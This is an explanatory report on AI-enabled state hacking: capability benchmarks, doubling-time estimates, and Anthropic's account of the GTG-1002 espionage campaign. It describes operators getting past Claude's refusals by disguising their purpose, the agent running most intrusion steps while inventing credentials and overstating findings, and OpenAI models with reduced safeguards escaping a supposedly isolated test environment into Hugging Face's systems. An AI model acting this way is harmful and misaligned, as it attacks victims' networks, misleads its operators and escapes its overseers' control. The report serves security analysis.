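# The competition between states in AI-enabled hacking, and whether defenders can keep pace

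## How states hack, what AI adds, and how the ability is measured

States break into one another's computer networks to spy, to steal money and technology, and to prepare sabotage for a future crisis. This work has long depended on the few people who can find a flaw in software, use it to break in, and move through an unfamiliar network undetected. AI models can now do a growing share of it. In November 2025 the American AI company Anthropic disclosed that a state-sponsored group, which it identified as Chinese, had used the company's coding agent to run most of an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations (Woodward and Rogoyski, *Sovereign by necessity?*, 2026). Seven months later the United States placed export controls on Anthropic's two most advanced models.

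Behind such measures lies a fear that a rival's models will outgrow one's own defences. The fear combines four claims:

1. Rival states' models are improving fast at hacking.
2. AI systems hack faster than skilled people do.
3. Defenders cannot keep pace.
4. Restricting access to the leading models slows rivals down.

Any of these claims can be true while the others are false. An AI system might finish an intrusion in a tenth of the time a human team needs and still fail because the defender patched the flaw a week earlier. A ban on foreign access to American models might keep out every foreign user and still achieve little if rivals have adequate models of their own. The claims also need different evidence, since laboratory tests can show that models improve, but only records of real intrusions and repairs can show who is winning.

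### The phases of an intrusion

An intrusion usually begins with reconnaissance, in which the attacker learns what machines and software the target runs and who works there. To gain initial access, the attacker may log in with a stolen or guessed password, or may use an exploit, a working method of taking control through a software flaw (a vulnerability). A flaw still unknown to the software's maker is called a zero-day, and it is especially valuable because no patch exists. Once inside, the intruder collects more passwords, moves from machine to machine (lateral movement), sets up ways of getting back in, and finally copies out the data (exfiltration). An intruder who intends sabotage may wait inside the network instead of stealing data.

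It is hard to say which of these phases takes the most human labour, because intelligence services do not publish that information. *Automation-Exploit* (2026), a paper on an automated attack system, offers an indirect measure. Mapping targets and extracting files for study took 77% of the system's running time, and exploitation took 20%. These figures measure machine time, and a step that is slow for a program may be quick for an experienced analyst. Automation removed much of the human labour in the 2025 campaign, but according to Woodward and Rogoyski, the operators still stepped in at a few decision points and had to check the model's work, because it overstated its findings and invented some results.

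### The services and their contractors

Five states dominate the public record of state hacking. In the United States, the main organisations are the National Security Agency and the military's Cyber Command, which buy much of their offensive capability from private companies. China's are the Ministry of State Security, a civilian intelligence service, and the People's Liberation Army, and both draw on contractors and universities. Russia divides the work among three services. The SVR collects foreign intelligence, the GRU conducts military operations, and the FSB handles counterintelligence and some espionage, according to Hive Security's *State sponsored threat actors 2026 deep dive*. North Korea's hackers answer mainly to its Reconnaissance General Bureau and steal both secrets and money for the regime.

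Iran has the Revolutionary Guards and an intelligence ministry, with a much looser fringe around them. DomainTools' *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes a decentralised mix of jihadist-aligned collectives, nationalists and influence networks that share targets and enemies but have no common command. EclecticIQ's analysts judge in *The Escalating Cyber Risk Landscape in Regional Conflicts* (2026) that Chinese groups are already inside critical networks, apparently in readiness for a crisis over Taiwan, and that Russia poses the most immediate danger to European infrastructure. Both companies sell threat intelligence and gain when customers take such threats seriously.

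### China's rule on newly found flaws

All these services need a steady supply of vulnerabilities, because each patch makes part of their stock useless. Chinese law provides one source. Since September 2021, regulations have required companies doing business in China to report software flaws to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of discovery. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026*, a legal guide, still lists this requirement. The regulations also bar researchers from publishing a flaw before a patch exists, unless they coordinate with the product's owner and the ministry, and from releasing code that shows how to exploit it. In the United States, researchers and firms report flaws voluntarily to the company whose product is at fault. American agencies keep some flaws for their own use, but no general law requires companies to send them every flaw they discover.

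Such a rule has a legitimate purpose, because a ministry that hears of flaws early can warn the people who run the software. Critics object to where the reports go next. Cary and Del Rosso (2023) found in *Sleight of hand*, an Atlantic Council study, that the ministry must share them with China's national emergency-response centre, which gives partner organisations access through its own database. The partners include the Beijing office of the 13th Bureau of the Ministry of State Security, and Beijing Topsec, a military contractor connected to the hack of the American insurer Anthem. An intelligence service can therefore read about a flaw while users of the product are still exposed to it.

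Outsiders can only infer what the service does with that knowledge. Microsoft saw Chinese groups use more zero-days after the rule took effect and called the rule a "likely" cause, though Cary and Del Rosso acknowledge that less than a year of data is too little to establish a trend. They also cite research by Recorded Future, a threat-intelligence vendor, which found signs in 2017 that the Ministry of State Security was withholding critical flaws from publication in a database it runs so that hackers could use them. Recorded Future's later analysis, *China's Zero-Day Pipeline*, lists money, certificates, honorary titles and better access to government contracts as inducements for contributing to that database. Microsoft, suspecting a leak, cut back the advance warnings it gives some Chinese security firms after a 2025 campaign against its SharePoint software targeted as many as 400 organisations,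 according to TechRadar's *Microsoft restricts access to its cyber early warning systems*.

AI could considerably increase the number of flaws reported to the Ministry of State Security. Cary and Del Rosso counted 151 companies that must supply flaws to the ministry. These companies employed at least 1,190 vulnerability researchers and delivered at least 1,955 flaws a year, fewer than two per researcher, though the researchers presumably had other work too. 360 Digital Security Group, a large Beijing firm, says its AI agent has found close to 1,000 previously unknown flaws, including some in Microsoft Office. Insurance Journal (2026) took that figure from Natto Thoughts, a group that researches Chinese cybersecurity. 360 sells security products, so it has a reason to advertise the number. If the number is roughly right, one company's software has found about half as many flaws as the ministry's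 partners used to deliver in a year. The reporting duty also appears to cover flaws in other companies' products.

Some observers, including the journalist Chang Che, expect the arrangement to hurt China in the end, because a state that is good at collecting flaws may be bad at repairing them. Che's essay, which InternetUA's *ШІ змінює правила кибербезпеки* (2026) summarises, cites a recent flaw in PHP, a language behind most of the world's websites. According to the internet-scanning firm Censys, American operators had patched more than a quarter of their exposed services a week after the flaw was disclosed, while Chinese operators had patched 4%.

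### Model, framework and operator

"AI hacking" involves a model, an agent framework and an operator. The model is the trained system that produces text and code, and a frontier model is one of the most capable at a given date. The agent framework, also called a harness or scaffold, is software that lets the model plan, use tools, read the results and continue over many steps. The operator is the person or team who picks the target, pays for the computing and decides what to do with the results.

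Each of the three affects what the combination can do. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that in late 2024 the best frameworks raised the average success rate on a software engineering benchmark by almost 40% over the best model in a minimal framework. That advantage later shrank, but while it lasted, a new model in a minimal framework did not match the previous generation's best agent. A state with good engineers and a second-rate model could therefore have outperformed one with a better model and weaker engineers.

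The operator's skill matters less than it did. The research organisation RAND gave people capture-the-flag challenges, hacking puzzles in which the solver breaks into a small system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Given eight hours and the chatbots of August 2025, both novices and technically trained participants found the harder puzzles very difficult. RAND's later *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* found that people without security expertise could solve all of them with the help of agents. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* reports on a randomised trial with 157 participants, which AISI commissioned to measure what AI adds to lower-skilled attackers.

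Who controls a model depends on how its developer releases it. The developer of a closed model keeps the parameters, the numbers that training produces, and gives users access through an interface it can monitor. It can ban abusers, tighten the safeguards or withdraw the model. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, run them on their own machines and modify them. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that open release has real benefits, such as privacy, low cost and freedom from a supplier's decisions. But the developer can never recall the copies, and users can remove the safeguards. Export controls and account bans can restrict access only to closed models. The leading open-weight models come from Chinese companies and trail the best closed models by some months.

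### Three kinds of test

Offensive cyber capability is the ability to find flaws, exploit them and move through a network to a goal. Testers measure it in three main ways. The simplest is a set of self-contained tasks that each test one skill, such as web exploitation, cryptography or reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). AISI compares models on 70 of these tasks. It rates 18 as within reach of someone with a technical background but little security experience, 25 as apprentice level, 19 as suited to a practitioner with three to ten years in the field, and 8 as expert level. A model gets five attempts at each task, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).

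A cyber range, which is a simulated network with planted flaws, tests whether a model can combine such skills. The best known in this debate is AISI's The Last Ones (TLO), a 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines in four sections. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the attacker's goal is to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. To reach it, the attacker has to explore the network, steal credentials, move between machines and reverse-engineer software, and nine milestones mark its progress. Runs can use up to 100 million tokens. When a model stalls partway, researchers can't tell from the record whether it lacked the hacking skill for that step or lost track of a long plan.

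TLO leaves out much of what makes intrusion difficult. The attacker starts with access to the network. No defenders watch it or respond, no defensive software blocks its tools, and it is not penalized for setting off alarms.

The third measure, the time horizon, converts success on many tasks into a length of human work. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and times them. The length of the task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, an average that one slow attempt cannot pull far upwards: for times of one hour and four hours it gives two hours, where the ordinary average gives two and a half. The model then tries the same tasks repeatedly, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and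 validity of AI time horizons*, write the curve as

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

where t is the human time for a task and p is the model's probability of success. The fit supplies the other two numbers: α is higher for abler models, and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At p = 50% the left side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is t = 2^(α/β). Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of two hours and a β of 0.6. The curve then gives it a 23% chance on an eight-hour task, and its 80% horizon is only 24 minutes. Two published horizons are comparable only if they use the same success rate.

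A two-hour horizon roughly describes the difficulty of the tasks a model can complete, not how long the model works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of METR's 228 tasks lacked valid human timings, so an expert's estimate was used instead. They also found that among tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones are hardly more difficult for AI, so a rise in the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is a much smaller achievement than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. They do not dispute the exponential growth in METR's chart. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates that the choice of tasks alone often makes a single model's horizon uncertain by a factor of two in either direction.

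Time horizons for hacking are based on even less data. AISI's testers timed people on just over a third of their narrow tasks and used expert estimates for the rest, according to *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and the strongest models of spring 2026 solved nearly all of them, so the suite has little room to measure more capable models. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm that has made its own estimates, worked with ten security professionals, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

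### From a test score to a real network

A good score can overstate what a model would achieve against a live target. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre observed in March 2026 that AI attackers of the time were noisy and fairly easy to detect, but noise does not lower a model's score on TLO. Espionage may also require an intruder to stay hidden for far longer than a 20-hour exercise, and no current range tests this. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reproduces figures from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, showing that about 42% of intrusions were discovered within a week, while about 39% went unnoticed for more than a month.

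The tests can also understate what models can do. AISI says its token limit and simple framework have this effect, and that performance on its ranges would probably keep rising beyond 100 million tokens. A low success rate may also be enough for a state, which can attack many targets. A model that succeeds once in ten attempts would have a 96% chance of getting into at least one of thirty equally weak and unconnected targets. The true figure would be lower, because real targets differ and a clumsy failure may warn the rest.

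A test of attack alone also doesn't measure the balance between attacker and defender, who may have the same model. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found no widely accepted criteria for assessing either side's AI (*AI and Cybersecurity*, 2026). Abilities shown in the laboratory do sometimes carry over to real networks. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a case from July 2026, when OpenAI's models were running with reduced safeguards in a test environment the company believed was isolated. The models obtained credentials, found an unknown vulnerability and reached the production systems of another company, Hugging Face.

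## Up to November 2025: AI as assistant, then as operator of a state campaign

Through 2024 and most of 2025, governments and AI companies broadly agreed that language models made state hackers more productive without giving them new abilities. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre set out an early version of this view in *Impact of AI on cyber threat*, published in January 2024. It expected the threat over the next two years to come from better versions of familiar techniques, with the clearest gains in reconnaissance and deceptive messages. It thought more advanced uses were unlikely before 2025.

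### Phishing text, translation and code

A month later Microsoft and OpenAI published cases from four countries. Microsoft tracks hacking groups by the infrastructure they use, and it shared its findings with OpenAI, which could then look for the same groups among its users. According to Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024), a GRU-linked Russian group that Microsoft calls Forest Blizzard asked for help with simple scripts and for information on satellite communications and radar imaging, which may have related to the war in Ukraine. A North Korean group looked up think tanks and experts on North Korea and drafted text probably meant for phishing them. An Iranian group connected to the Revolutionary Guards generated phishing emails, including one posing as a message from an international development agency.

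Of the two Chinese groups in the report, one asked the models for translations and help with scripts. The other used them like a search engine, to look up foreign intelligence agencies and prominent people. When it asked for code that looked malicious, the model declined. Microsoft and OpenAI closed all the accounts. They had seen no significant attack that used the models they monitored.

Google's findings a year later were similar. State-backed groups from more than 20 countries had used its Gemini chatbot but had not found new techniques or vulnerabilities with its help, according to TechTarget's *Google details adversarial AI activity on Gemini*. Sandra Joyce, a vice-president at Google Threat Intelligence, later described the use up to January 2025 as mostly for productivity. As late as October 2025, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reported no evidence that the company's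 models had given attackers new offensive capabilities.

These companies were reporting on their own products, so they had a reason to conclude that their models gave attackers little help. Each could also see only its own users, so a service that ran an open-weight model on its own machines would not appear in any of these reports.

### Signs of change during 2025

By June 2025, Forest Blizzard, which other researchers call APT28, was using malware against Ukraine that queried a language model during the operation. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reports that the malware used Qwen, an open-weight Chinese model, to generate commands for collecting documents and system information. Ordinary malware carries its commands ready-made, and Google had not previously seen malware query a language model in a live operation. The commands were short, and a programmer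 could easily have written them in advance, so the case shows experimentation more than a gain in capability.

In the other cases in Google's report, published on 5 November 2025, AI still looks like an assistant, though it now helped with more stages of an intrusion. A suspected Chinese group used Gemini for reconnaissance, phishing, lateral movement and exfiltration, including on cloud systems it did not know well. North Korean hackers used Gemini to research cryptocurrency wallets and write lures, some in Spanish. An Iranian group that had relied on public tools used Gemini to help develop its own malware. The group pasted in a script containing its control server's address and an encryption key, which Google used to disrupt its campaign.

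The security firm Volexity concluded in October 2025 that a group it tracks as UTA0388, and believes to be linked to China, was using language models. It based this partly on the pace and variety of the group's campaigns and partly on decisions that made no sense, according to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*.

Forecasters still thought full autonomy was some way off. In May 2025, the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* rated fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks as "unlikely" before 2027 and predicted that skilled people would have to remain involved, but it also warned that technical surprise was likely. In *Tipping the Scales*, a September study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Withers (2025) judged that AI's practical effects on hacking were "largely incremental for now". Withers acknowledged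 that public reporting often lags behind what states can do, but expected a shorter lag than with earlier technologies because private companies were driving AI progress.

### The GTG-1002 campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity on Claude Code, its coding agent. Over the next ten days it mapped the operation, banned accounts as it found them and notified affected organisations. It made the case public on 13 November, named the group GTG-1002 and attributed the group with high confidence to the Chinese state. Most of what outsiders know about the campaign comes from Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025).

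The human operators picked about thirty targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. They also built an agent framework that divided each operation among several instances of Claude and tracked progress. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work, but the operators got it to cooperate by disguising their purpose. Anthropic reconstructed the division of labour after that as follows.

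| Phase | Claude's part | The operators' part |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of targets | Very little | Chose the targets and started the framework |
| Reconnaissance | Mapped networks and services at several targets in parallel | Gave general direction |
| Finding and exploiting flaws | Found flaws, wrote exploits and tested them (1–4 hours in one example) | Reviewed the findings and approved the break-in (2–10 minutes) |
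| Credentials and lateral movement | Collected credentials and worked out which systems each one opened | Reviewed the credentials and authorised access to the most sensitive systems |
| Data collection | Searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value (2–6 hours in one example) | Approved what to take (5–20 minutes) |
| Documentation | Kept full records, so that work could resume or change hands | Apparently passed continuing access to other teams |

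In its announcement, Anthropic said humans made perhaps four to six critical decisions per target. The main ones were whether to move from reconnaissance to exploitation, whether to use stolen credentials to go further into the network, and which data to copy out and keep. *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* cites a Wall Street Journal report of human instructions as short as "yes, continue".

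Anthropic estimated that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work and that people contributed 10 to 20% of the total effort. It inferred this from the tempo, the volume of requests and the pattern of activity, but it did not publish a calculation, and the split depends heavily on what one counts. In the two timed examples above, people account for between 1% and 14% of the hours. The human share would be much larger if it included building the framework, which Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, called the hardest part of the system in an interview for CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*.

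It was still a large step from what Klein's team had seen in March 2025, when hackers copied and pasted from a chatbot to build malware and phishing lures. In a case Anthropic described that summer, an intruder had used Claude much more extensively, but people directed the operation throughout.

Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful break-ins, which would be 10 to 20% of the targets if it means three to six. CyberScoop's article opens by saying that the group breached at least thirty organisations, but Anthropic claimed only that the group had targeted that many. According to Anthropic, the victims included major technology corporations and government agencies, but it did not name them or describe the damage.

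Early reports also exaggerated the speed. Anthropic's announcement first gave the rate as thousands of requests per second. The next day the company corrected this to thousands of requests at the peak, "often multiple per second". Anthropic believes human hackers could not match even the lower rate, and it treats the rate as proof that Claude was working on its own rather than just answering an operator's questions. The rate supports that conclusion, but it doesn't show that the group reached its goals sooner than a skilled team would have, because many of the requests may have achieved nothing.

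The campaign had two evident technical limits. The group relied overwhelmingly on common open-source tools, such as network scanners and password crackers, and its own code connected them to the model. Claude's output was also unreliable. For example, it reported credentials that did not work and presented publicly available information as a discovery. The group had to check every result, which used up some of the time that automation saved. Anthropic regards this as a remaining obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

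### The dispute over what it proved

Many security researchers were unimpressed, mainly because Anthropic published no indicators of compromise. These are traces, such as server addresses and file fingerprints, that let other organisations check for the same attacker, and reports on intrusions normally include them. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, added that the techniques were all off the shelf and that defenders could already detect them. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, contrasted Anthropic's report with a recent advisory on Chinese espionage from American and allied agencies, which did include detailed indicators.

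Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research laboratories and others with which it has information-sharing agreements, and did not want to release them to the general public. This partly answers the complaint, since some outside experts could examine the evidence. But an organisation that did not receive the indicators could not find out whether it had been a target unless Anthropic had notified it.

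Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic for the disclosure but asked for details that indicators would not provide. She asked which tasks AI had accelerated compared with standard tools, and how often the model had failed or people had stepped in. Anthropic's two timed examples cover only a small part of this. Without a comparison run using conventional automation, nobody can say how much of the campaign depended on Claude.

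Other critics questioned Anthropic's motives. The company sells Claude to the defenders it was warning, and its report ended by recommending AI for defence. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused it of using dubious studies to frighten people so that regulators would eliminate open-source models, according to The Stack. LeCun had an interest too, because Meta had built much of its AI strategy on models that anyone could download. The disclosure revealed that Anthropic's safeguards had failed for a time, which was awkward for the company, but it could also serve as advertising by showing how powerful Claude was.

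A Chinese state group's use of an American model is puzzling, because the developer could watch what the group did. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, would have expected such a group to build something in-house, and suggested to CyberScoop that the hackers wanted to be seen, as a message to Washington. There is no direct evidence for this. Just Security's *The Era of AI-Orchestrated Hacking Has Begun* points to a more ordinary motive. Many Chinese groups operate as businesses that break into large numbers of organisations and sell what they find to government and commercial customers. Such a business would want to automate, and might have chosen the best tool it could get.

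The attribution is plausible but hard for outsiders to check. Klein cited infrastructure and behaviour that overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state groups, and targets that matched the likely goals of the Ministry of State Security. The operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seem to have stopped for a Chinese holiday. Klein said there was further evidence that he could not disclose. A spokesman for China's foreign ministry said China does not support hacking.

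Those who thought the campaign important mostly accepted that its tools were unremarkable. Just Security considered the tempo new, and Woodward and Rogoyski, writing in 2026, similarly stressed orchestration and volume. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, described people moving from operating attacks to supervising them. Its memo *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks* describes the case as apparently the first publicly known one in which AI autonomously carried out multi-step attacks on well-defended targets. But the memo also says that such operations exploit existing gaps such as unpatched systems and default passwords, which suggests that at least some of the defences were weak.

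Claude's use of common tools and its invented findings are good reasons to doubt that it was an exceptional hacker, but they do not undermine the claim that a few people could now supervise many intrusions at once. Klein estimated that the campaign would otherwise have taken a team of about ten. That is only one company's estimate, but saving labour matters a great deal to an intelligence service short of skilled staff. Even Murray, who doubted much of the account, thought it would be foolish for defenders to assume that AI hacking would remain poor.

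The campaign did not strictly refute the NCSC's forecast either, since people still approved the important steps. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025) announced a hearing on the campaign and used the phrase "AI-Assisted, Partially Autonomous", which fits the published facts better than some of the headlines did. Logan Graham, who runs the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, testified at the hearing on 17 December (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026).

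Just Security also concluded that Anthropic could discover the campaign and cut it off only because the hackers were using a closed model.

### Why costs might favour attackers

Two months before the campaign became public, Withers argued in the CNAS study that even if both sides have equally good models, one may find it easier to pay for their use. He accepted that AI had so far helped defenders on balance, and examined what might reverse that.

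Traditional security software costs very little to run, so a company that has bought a scanner can check ten thousand machines for not much more than the price of checking ten. That suits defenders, who have to protect everything they own, while an attacker needs only one way in. But every run of a frontier model uses expensive computing, and a longer run often gives a better result. The defender's bill therefore grows with the size of the network, while an attacker can spend the same amount per machine and examine only a few promising ones.

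Suppose a thorough search by the best available model costs $1,000 per system. A company with 10,000 systems would pay $10 million to search them all, but an attacker could search twenty of them for $20,000. These invented figures show how a defender with far more money than its attacker could still be unable to match the attacker's effort on each system.

Falling prices may not solve the problem. Withers noted that the price of a given level of ability had fallen at least tenfold a year since 2020, so the company in the example could repeat last year's search for $1 million. But developers kept launching their newest models at tens of dollars per million output tokens, and by then the attacker might be using one of those. That would help the attacker only if the newer model found flaws that the older one had missed. Withers expected that it would, because complex software contains a practically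 inexhaustible supply of them.

The argument depends on how much the best tools continue to gain from additional spending, and Withers presents it as a possibility that applies mainly to determined, well-funded attackers. It is weaker for software that many organisations share, because the developer can pay for one search and send the repair to every customer, while an attacker who finds a flaw must keep it secret. Companies do not get this benefit for their own settings, passwords and custom programs. GTG-1002 is little help in judging the argument because Anthropic did not publish the campaign's cost. The better test is how defenders' spending and repairs have fared since.

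Withers also expected unreliable AI to hurt defenders more than attackers, and the campaign illustrates this. When Claude invented a credential, the operators lost some time and tried something else. A defensive system that falsely reports an intrusion may shut down working computers at a hospital or bank, so defenders have more reason to keep a person in charge of each decision, even though this slows their response.

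## January to May 2026: cyber ability doubles in months

In early 2026, two groups independently tried to measure how fast AI models were getting better at hacking. Both measured time horizons and found them doubling every six months or faster.

### Two estimates of the doubling time

The first group, Lyptus Research, is a small Australian non-profit. It grew out of grants that funded its founder's career change, according to *3 months career transition into ai safety research software engineering* (Peters). Lyptus tested models from GPT-2 (2019) to the leading models of February 2026. *Import AI 452* (Clark, 2026) lists seven benchmarks, ranging from simple command-line exercises to the exploitation of real published flaws. Ten offensive security professionals helped Lyptus establish how long 291 tasks take humans.

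The horizon doubled every 9.8 months across all models since 2019, and every 5.7 months across those released since 2024. At a 50% success rate, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 3.2 hours and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex had one of 3.1 hours, both above the trend. Clark co-founded Anthropic, but he quotes these figures directly from the study, and Lyptus has published its data.

The horizon also depends heavily on how much computing the tester pays for. Lyptus normally allowed two million tokens per task. With ten million, GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, The Decoder reported. At the rate of improvement since 2024, a gain that large would take about ten months. A well-funded service could therefore let an existing model run for longer and get more out of it than a standard test suggests.

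An earlier study by the same founder shows that the absolute numbers mean little outside the test that produced them. According to *extending cyber task horizons* (2025), Peters found in mid-2025 that the best models had a horizon of only six minutes, with a doubling time of about five months. Growth at that pace could not have turned six minutes into three hours by February. Most of the difference probably comes from the method, since the earlier study gave models one attempt at each task and relied on AI-assisted guesses for many of the human times. The doubling times from the two studies are still fairly close.

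The second group, AISI, used its suite of self-contained hacking tasks and a stricter success rate of 80%. In November 2025 it estimated a doubling time of eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, based on progress since reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) arrived in late 2024. Because this estimate relied on few models, AISI recalculated it leaving out each model in turn and got between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

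If the horizon doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(m/d) in m months. The last column of the table gives this factor for one year.

| Estimate | Success rate | Doubling time | Growth in 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyptus, hacking, models since 2019 | 50% | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
| Lyptus, hacking, models since 2024 | 50% | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| AISI, hacking, estimate of November 2025 | 50% and 80% | 8 months | 2.8 times |
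| AISI, hacking, estimate of February 2026 | 80% | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| AISI's calculation from METR's data, general software work since late 2024 | 80% | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |

The differences between the recent estimates deserve little weight, because each estimate uses few models and few long tasks. But even a small difference in doubling time compounds. Over two years, a doubling time of 4.7 months gives about 34-fold growth, while one of 5.7 months gives about 19-fold.

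### What the trend predicted, and what happened

AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. A forecaster who assumed a doubling every 4.7 months would have expected models to reach 94 minutes after a year. Reaching eight hours would have taken almost five doublings, or about 23 months, so the forecast date would have been in the second half of 2027.

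Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and offered it only to selected organisations. Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, tested soon afterwards, completed five of them every time, and the sixth as well once AISI removed its token limit. Six tasks are too few to establish an eight-hour horizon, but progress had clearly been faster than the earlier trend predicted. AISI could not tell whether the two models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

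Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reached a similar conclusion from a wider set of tests. Epoch, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and fitted a straight line to the results since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that line (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some of the scores came from developers, who have an interest in showing a large advance, but AISI's ranges, which no developer runs, also contributed to the jump.

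Future extrapolations could just as easily be too high. A curve fitted to past scores does not include the causes of the growth, so it cannot show when money, chips or good training methods will run short. AISI calls the curve an imperfect model, not a prediction or a law.

A model that can handle tasks six times as long will not get into six times as many networks. Some networks will have no flaw it can reach, and a model with a shorter horizon could already have entered others.

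### Attacks on a whole network

In March 2026, the NCSC reviewed eighteen months of progress on a simulated attack on a company network and put the cost of an attempt by a model at about £65. A human expert would need about 20 hours to complete TLO, AISI's simulated corporate attack. At an illustrative rate of £50 an hour, that would cost £1,000, enough for about fifteen attempts by a model.

But in March those attempts still fell short. Opus 4.6, the best model on TLO before April, completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps. The security testing company Irregular found a similar weakness in GPT-5.3 Codex. According to Irregular's *Model Evaluation*, the model was strong on clearly defined tasks but completed none of the company's end-to-end attack scenarios. Its performance fell when it had to coordinate a long operation or make decisions under time pressure.

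Mythos Preview was the first model to complete TLO. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it succeeded in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. GPT-5.5 then completed TLO in two of ten attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

The results show that a complete attack had become possible, at least on a network with no defenders. Ten attempts are too few to show which of the two models was better, because three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

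GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview also scored almost equally on AISI's expert-level tasks, averaging 71.4% and 68.6%. GPT-5.4 averaged 52.4% and Opus 4.7 48.6%. These tasks typically require more than ten years of experience, and no model had completed one before April 2025. AISI had earlier published a score of 73% for Mythos Preview, and the difference between that model's two scores is larger than the difference between it and GPT-5.5.

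Neither model completed AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on an industrial control system. Such systems run physical equipment in places like power stations and water works. Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary computer network that leads to the industrial equipment, so its failure is only weak evidence that it could not attack the equipment itself.

By May that reassurance no longer held. AISI had tested a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a version saved later in the model's development, and it completed TLO in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. GPT-5.5's figure for TLO had also risen, to three of ten.

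The two versions also explain some of the disagreement over whether Mythos Preview was exceptional. According to Epoch AI, the early version, which some testers had used, was close to GPT-5.5. The version Anthropic gave its partners was much stronger. Models were already scoring near the maximum on several of the benchmarks first used to compare Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5, so even a much better model could score only slightly higher.

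### From TLO to Zero Energy

The spring scores are now well out of date. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that by July, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could consistently take over AISI's simulated corporate network. Mythos 5 also completed 36.7% of its runs on Irregular's end-to-end scenarios, up from 29.2% for Mythos Preview. GPT-5.3 Codex had completed none a few months earlier.

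AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, in which a model has to find a way through that the builders did not intend. Designers normally plant a chain of flaws for the attacker to find, but Zero Energy has no planted route. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes an enterprise network whose builders had considered likely threats and put the design through a security review.

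OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, which had mastered the older range in the summer, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The NCSC's March figure of £65 was for an attempt on a different network, so the two prices aren't strictly comparable, but an attempt still costs less than $100 and now achieves far more.

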